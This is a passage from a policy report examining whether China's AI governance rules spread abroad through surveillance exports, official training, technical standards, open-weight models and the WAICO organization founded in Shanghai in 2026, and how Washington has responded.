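They also found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage-point higher chance of a Chinese deal in the same year, though the margin of error is about as large as the estimate. They found no such link for purchases from the United States or for purchases by mature democracies.

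That pattern makes it very hard to tell what effect the technology has. Suppose a president who faces mass protests orders Chinese cameras in March and starts jailing bloggers in June. A researcher would see repression rise after the purchase even if the president would have jailed the bloggers without the cameras. Economists call this problem selection, meaning that governments already about to become more repressive choose the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that elections deteriorated in undemocratic countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but they suggest that both the purchases and the deterioration came from a government's decision to tighten control. Elections also deteriorated in undemocratic countries that bought the technology from the United States during unrest, although this estimate is less precise. Only 1 of 21 heavy buyers of Chinese technology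 democratized, compared with 5 of 23 light buyers, but these are too few cases to support a conclusion.

Countries that receive Huawei projects may already differ from those that don't, and Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), make the most serious attempt to account for this. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used countries without one to estimate how much digital repression it would have had without the project. They fitted the estimate to the country's record before the project, then compared it with what happened afterward. In autocracies, Huawei projects increased surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and the punishment of people for what they posted online, but Carter and Carter found no effect on any of these in democracies.

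Their method can account for a government that was always repressive, because its past record shows this, but not fully for one that turns repressive just as it buys the technology. Two of their other findings make this less worrying. Neither autocracy nor recent coup attempts made a country more likely to receive Huawei projects, and wider growth in a country's digital infrastructure didn't bring more repression. But coup attempts are a poor proxy for street protests, which matter more in the results of Beraja and colleagues.

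The split between autocracies and democracies also counts against the idea that technology carries its own rules. If Huawei equipment imposed a Chinese way of governing, democracies should show some sign of it. Democracies whose institutions an elected leader has weakened, such as India, are an exception, according to a Stanford CDDRL summary of the work. They seem more likely to use the technology to shut down the internet or monitor the media, but even there its use depends mainly on the buyer's politics.

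The studies therefore support a limited Beijing effect through infrastructure. Chinese technology probably helps autocrats do more of what the Chinese state does, including surveillance. Neither Beraja and colleagues nor Carter and Carter measured whether buyers rewrote their data or AI laws to resemble China's. Uganda's government ignored its own privacy laws while Huawei's engineers helped the police. It passed new restrictions on online speech in 2022, but it had been passing surveillance and speech laws since at least 2010.

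### Training foreign officials

Training could spread rules more directly than cameras do, because an official can go home and draft the kind of rules a lecturer in Beijing described. According to Freedom House's 2018 survey of 65 countries, Chinese officials had held trainings or seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of them. The World's *China exports its restrictive internet policies to dozens of countries* (2018) dates the seminars from early 2017. China's foreign ministry called the findings "purely fictional", according to Asia Times.

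Freedom House's number counts every country with at least one participant, so a country that sent a single delegation counts as much as one that sent hundreds of people. It covers only the 65 countries in the survey, which Freedom House chose to represent different regions and types of government. Many of the participants had no power to write laws. The sessions that Shahbaz describes for the Philippines, Thailand and the Arab states were largely for journalists and media managers. Freedom House does not seem to have updated the count, which predates all of China's binding AI rules.

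In November 2017, officials from Belt and Road countries attended a two-week seminar on "cyberspace management" aimed at regulators. They toured a company whose products track negative public opinion in real time and help to "guide" it. The visit appears to have promoted products as much as it taught law.

Shahbaz acknowledges that it is not always clear what happens at China's seminars for foreign officials, but says that Vietnamese officials attended one in April 2017 and that Vietnam adopted a cybersecurity law "that closely mimics China's own" in 2018. Uganda and Tanzania passed restrictive cybercrime and media laws after Chinese companies and officials became more active there. Vietnam is the strongest of the three cases, and Erie and Streinz also say that it borrowed from China's cybersecurity law. But the two laws' data-storage rules differ, which counts against close mimicry.

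Passing a law after attending a seminar in China is weak evidence that the seminar influenced the law. More than half the countries in the survey had sent someone to China, and governments everywhere were writing internet laws at the time, so many would have passed one soon after a seminar by coincidence. A ministry that is already drafting a cybersecurity law also has a good reason to send its staff. A better test would compare drafts from before and after a seminar, or governments that attended with similar ones that did not, but Freedom House did neither.

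China has also run 60 courses on technical standards since 2015 for nearly 2,000 officials and experts from more than 110 countries, an official told Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. That averages fewer than 20 people per country over a decade. The courses may build useful contacts, but we can't tell from attendance figures whether anyone changed a rule because of them.

### Technical standards

Most international technical standards are voluntary, including those that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish on subjects from screw threads to AI risk management. A standard becomes binding when a law refers to it. It can also become binding in practice, such as when a government buys only equipment that meets it. Pakistan's long-term economic plan with China, for example, calls for Pakistan to adopt China's digital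 television standard. Once broadcasters switched to that standard, anyone selling television sets there would have to support it, even if no law required it.

China submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, about 16% more than in 2024, according to figures from China's market regulator reported in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li, 2026). A proposal is only a request that other countries start work on a standard, and they can reject or rewrite it. The regulator separately counted 285 published standards whose development China had led, up 27%. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the 285 as standards that China "attempted to lead", which makes them sound unfinished.

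Both totals cover every field, so they overstate China's influence on AI. The regulator named AI among the fields for its proposals, but its examples of published standards were new energy, smart grids, traditional medicine and brain-computer interfaces. *China deepens standards cooperation* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Chinese experts sit on about 99% of ISO's technical committees, but China leads only around 10%. China also adopts standards from abroad, and had converted 88.9% of international standards into domestic ones by the end of 2025, according to *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (Henan Provincial Government, 2026).

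China's AI rules could plausibly shape international ones through standards committees. China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) writes technical requirements for AI at home. It is also the national counterpart of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), and a second Chinese committee plays the same role for AI. The experts who work on Chinese requirements can therefore propose similar ones abroad. A method for testing training data or marking AI-made images could become an international standard fairly easily, but a list of banned political topics could not, because other countries' delegates would have to agree to it.

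China can avoid that obstacle by dealing with governments one at a time. It promoted mutual recognition of more than 500 standards with other countries between 2020 and 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's standard, so neither has to adopt the other's text. Much of this has little to do with AI. The official quoted in Huanqiu counted more than 250 mutually recognized standards with Russia on civil aircraft and coal.

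Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, report that China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. If either country made such a standard compulsory, that would be one of the clearest cases of Chinese AI rules entering foreign law. But Wong and Fedasiuk don't name the standards, describe what they require, or say whether either government has put them into a law or a tender. An announcement could mean a finished technical text or just a plan to write one.

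### Open-weight models

An open-weight model can carry the effects of Chinese rules abroad without any agreement between governments. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download and run, and these are increasingly popular in other countries. Some of the changes a company makes to satisfy Chinese rules stay in the model when people use it abroad.

TC260-003, a set of security requirements for generative AI, shows how Chinese models come to carry China's rules. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, a developer must sample 4,000 items from each source of training text and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. The requirements also cover how a model should respond to sensitive questions, and companies must suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers.

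Only some of these controls still affect a model after someone downloads it. Suspension policies and keyword filters are part of the online service, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. The choice of training text and any training in how to answer political questions still have an effect, because they shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Wong and Fedasiuk write that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and repeat official positions on Taiwan. They add that locally run copies still reflect the approved training text after researchers remove the basic filters.

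Their article gives examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how often the bias appears or whether it extends to less famous subjects. The examples also don't isolate the effect of TC260-003. Censors had removed a great deal from the Chinese-language internet long before any developer collected it, and a model trained on what remained would probably lean toward official views even without AI rules. Companies also have to pass the government's test of sensitive questions before launch, which gives them another reason to train their models to give the approved answers.

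Users can undo some of this censorship. A company in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model can train it further on uncensored history, but this takes skill, computing power and knowledge of what is missing. Many companies won't do it. If the model answers farmers' questions about maize, Taiwan may never come up. The censorship is a real problem for a school that uses the same model to teach history, and the school may not notice it.

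Political content in models is the closest thing to a Beijing effect through company practice, because Chinese developers export some of China's restrictions with their products. It is still a weak version of Bradford's mechanism, because a company in Nairobi that uses such a model isn't following Chinese rules and could release a model that criticizes Beijing without breaking any law that applies to it.

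Foreign companies have followed Chinese speech rules outside China when Beijing pressed them to. In 2018 Delta, United and American Airlines gave in to demands to list Taiwan as part of China on their websites. The CAC blocked Marriott's website and booking app after a customer survey listed Taiwan and Tibet as countries, and restored them once the hotel chain apologized. Those companies risked losing business in China, but a developer with no customers there can use a downloaded Chinese model without that risk, and Beijing can't take the model back.

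Adopting a Chinese model doesn't change a country's law either. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the law may change later, because Chinese firms have made investments or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. A ministry with Huawei equipment in its data center, Chinese advisers and cheap Chinese models might adopt Chinese-style rules simply because they are convenient. That could happen, particularly in a country with few AI specialists, but Wong and Fedasiuk name no country that has introduced an algorithm register or an audit of training data for this reason.

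## Does Beijing want its AI rules adopted abroad, and how have governments responded?

In its formal proposals on AI governance, China does not ask other governments to adopt its rules on chatbots, algorithms or labels. The proposals promote national sovereignty, equal access to AI and help for developing countries, and leave each government to write its own laws. Many developing countries have welcomed the offer of help, and by November 2026 China counted 38 founding members of the organization it set up in Shanghai. Some American analysts expect Chinese rules to spread anyway, because countries that buy Chinese technology may find it convenient to adopt them.

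### What China has proposed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its opening, which China (2025) resubmitted to a UN science commission, calls on countries to give development and security equal weight and to reach consensus through dialogue. Under a later passage, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. This is nearly the opposite of a Brussels effect, because a Chinese company selling a chatbot in Indonesia would follow Indonesian rules.

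The principle of sovereignty still serves Beijing's interests. A government that accepts it has less reason to object when China censors its chatbots, and can use the same argument to defend its own censorship. Erie and Streinz saw data sovereignty spreading in much this way. But a government can accept the principle without adopting Chinese-style rules, and Brazil could also invoke it to defend a law modeled on the EU's.

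In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, which endorsed training, technology sharing and a fair business environment. The United States also supported it, and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. The assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding, so the number of co-sponsors is very weak evidence of demand for China's domestic rules.

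China followed the resolution that September with an action plan on capacity building, in which it promised ten training programs for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind", as translated in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan covers computing infrastructure, data, energy use and safety testing. Under the plan, countries would develop technical standards through existing international bodies such as ISO.

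Wong and Fedasiuk see traces of China's domestic approach in these proposals, including respect for political systems, the elimination of algorithmic bias and "high-quality" data. Respect for political systems sounds characteristic of Beijing, but the other two are weak evidence of that approach because the EU's AI Act also regulates bias and the quality of training data in high-risk systems.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic bloc that includes China, Russia, India and most of Central Asia, has gone further. Its leaders agreed to strengthen coordination of "governance rules, and technical standards", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Members could eventually end up adopting China's rules, since China has more than any other member. But the leaders made respect for national sovereignty a condition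 and did not name any Chinese rule as the model.

### The organization in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 26, 2025, when Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents the organization as an answer to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Then, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

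The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). It sets out the organization's purposes, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. Xinhua described three areas of work:

- Training, joint research and technical cooperation, which are the priority.
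- Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, supporting open-source software, and promoting the use of AI across the economy.
- Supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

Xinhua's account describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and mentions no power to write binding rules or punish members. According to Xinhua, membership won't affect a country's dealings with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. That wording doesn't rule out constraints that members consider necessary, but members would have to agree on them first.

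Technical standards are the most likely way for Chinese rules to spread through WAICO. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions, followed by making systems work together. If WAICO members agreed on a common format for hidden labels, for example, China could offer the one its companies already use. The format would still not determine which content members must label or ban.

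China's claim to be supporting the UN is open to dispute. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarizing Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seems less worried. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

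### Who joined, and who stayed away

Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists the 29 original signatories of the agreement to create an organization for AI cooperation. They include ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, counting China. Eight more signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

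| Region | Signed July 16 | Signed July 30–31 | Notable names on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | Egypt, Nigeria |
| Southeast Asia | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | None | Turkmenistan |
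| Rest of Asia | China, Oman, Pakistan | Iran | India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | Argentina, Mexico, United States |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | Britain, all EU members |

Many governments sent representatives to Shanghai but did not sign. The conference that opened the day after the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, yet none of the three is listed as a signatory. India's labeling rules have more in common with China's than those of most WAICO members do, but its absence is a reason for caution about attributing that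 similarity to Chinese influence.

On November 9, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China would work to get it running, according to Yicai. China had become the first country to ratify the agreement three days earlier, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). Many countries have signed, but WAICO has almost no track record, so it is too early to look for its influence in any country's law.

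### What members want from China

China mostly offers practical help. At the July conference Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centers with regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and said China would help 30 countries use Mazu, its AI system for weather warnings.

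The training pledge is modest. Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, it comes to fewer than 40 people per country, or about eight a year. Eight well-placed officials could still matter in a small ministry that has no AI specialists. Their effect on the law would depend on what they study, since a regulator who learns how algorithm filing works is more likely to propose a similar rule at home than an engineer who learns to adapt a language model.

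The clearest case of a Chinese AI policy spreading to Southeast Asia is a plan to promote AI use. Wong and Fedasiuk report that China and ASEAN agreed in September 2025 to pursue a joint "AI Plus" plan modeled on Beijing's strategy for getting businesses and public services to use AI. The two sides also agreed to launch an AI safety network in 2026 and to remove barriers to cross-border data flows. The agreement on data flows fits poorly with the idea that China is exporting strict data controls.

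Some WAICO members want to sell AI as well as receive it. Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian technology and expertise in foreign markets. Russia develops its own large language models, so a WAICO that only helped Chinese companies win customers would work against one of Russia's stated reasons for joining.

WAICO members also keep dealing with Washington. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, nine months before they joined WAICO. Both promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. A government that needs chips, customers and training has good reason to accept offers from both sides.

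Vietnam joined cautiously. A chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence, signed for it two weeks after the main ceremony. Togo and Brunei sent ministers to sign at the same meeting. Scheduling may explain the difference, but Vietnam has many reasons to keep some distance from Beijing, including rival claims in the South China Sea.

It is hard to say whether governments get what they want. China has delivered infrastructure, and anyone can download its open-weight models. But the 2026 pledges are only months old, and counting course attendees would not show whether their countries became better at building or regulating AI.

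### Kazakhstan shows that joining and copying are separate choices

Kazakhstan is one of WAICO's most enthusiastic members. Its deputy prime minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the agreement, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai for the conference. Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI.

Eight months earlier, Tokayev had signed an AI law that draws mainly on the EU's. In the same month, Kazakhstan announced a deal worth up to $2 billion for advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. It also joined an organization led by China within a year of both.

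Kazakhstan passed its AI law before it joined WAICO, so the law can't show how membership will affect Kazakh lawmakers. It does show that China did not make a Chinese-style law a condition of joining, and that Kazakhstan saw no conflict between European rules and cooperation with China. Brazil likewise joined while its Congress was considering a bill that resembles the EU's AI Act. Kazakhstan's future amendments to its law will be a better test. If they add an algorithm register or require platforms to look for unlabeled AI content, and Kazakh officials credit WAICO, that will show that membership influenced the law.

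### The American worry

Wong and Fedasiuk fear that such changes are coming. They argue that China's approach could spread through standards bodies, diplomatic agreements, and the bundling of governance with infrastructure, and they consider bundling the most consequential. If a country buys Chinese equipment and then adopts Chinese-style rules, Chinese products will already comply with them. More people will then buy those products, which gives the country more reason to keep the rules.

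American companies would then have three bad options in each such country. They could build a special version of their model, which may cost more than a small market is worth. They could leave the market to Chinese competitors. Or they could comply and suppress answers that the government dislikes, at the risk of a backlash at home. Google faced this choice in China, where it launched a censored search engine in 2006 and pulled out in 2010. Its 2018 plan to return collapsed after employees protested. Wong and Fedasiuk think that generative AI would be harder to censor than search, because a company can remove a link more easily than it can predict everything a model might write.

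Adopting these rules would have real drawbacks for other countries. Wong and Fedasiuk point to Apple, which delayed several features in Europe and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act. That is a competition law, so the example shows that foreign rules can be burdensome, but it is not evidence either way on whether Chinese rules are spreading.

They offer little evidence that other countries have adopted China's AI rules. They document Chinese proposals, infrastructure contracts, cooperation agreements and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards as a reference for ASEAN. Their closest example of adoption is the unspecified joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. They discuss the rules that would hurt American companies most, such as training-data audits and registers of approved algorithms, as a hypothetical. They also refer to "the rules Beijing is pushing other countries to adopt",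 but the formal proposals do not show Beijing pushing those rules on anyone.

The supposed advantage for Chinese companies also depends on countries copying the content of the rules, not just their form. Vietnam banned the film *Barbie* in 2023 over a map that it said showed China's claims in the South China Sea. If Vietnam tested chatbots the way China does, a model trained to give Beijing's answers could fail on questions about those claims. Chinese developers would then have to build a Vietnamese version, as would their American rivals. Shared technical requirements, such as a common metadata format, would favor Chinese companies more reliably.

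The forecast is still plausible. A country may buy equipment years before it regulates AI, and by the time its laws show Chinese influence, American companies may have lost their chance to compete. To test the forecast, researchers would need to check whether countries with more Chinese infrastructure later write more rules like China's.

### Washington's response

The Trump administration shares some of these concerns. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. According to the plan, many of these bodies have promoted burdensome regulation, and Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan calls on American officials to push in these bodies for rules that favor innovation and reflect American values. It also calls for government tests of whether Chinese models repeat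 Communist Party talking points.

The same plan calls for the United States to export "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards" to countries that join an American AI alliance. Its text ties technology to standards more openly than WAICO's stated aims do. Kenya's government could fairly conclude that both China and the United States hope to spread their preferences through the technology they export.

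Washington is also wary of international AI governance that China doesn't lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected international efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, despite strong American objections, the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI that Secretary-General Guterres had set up, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

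Wong and Fedasiuk think this aversion helps Beijing. They want the United States to take part in multilateral bodies and look for common ground with countries like Japan, Singapore and India, which are developing their own approaches. They argue that China's engagement can earn it diplomatic and reputational rewards even if it has been "more performative than substantive", so their case doesn't depend on the forecast about Chinese rules.

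When Kenya or Brazil signs an agreement in Shanghai, Beijing gains a partner and some support for its claim to speak for developing countries, even if neither country changes its laws. China may also attract more members by not asking them to change their laws. If WAICO had required members to adopt China's rules on algorithm filing or Core Socialist Values, Brazil would probably have stayed out, and Kazakhstan would have had to rewrite a law its president had signed only eight months earlier.
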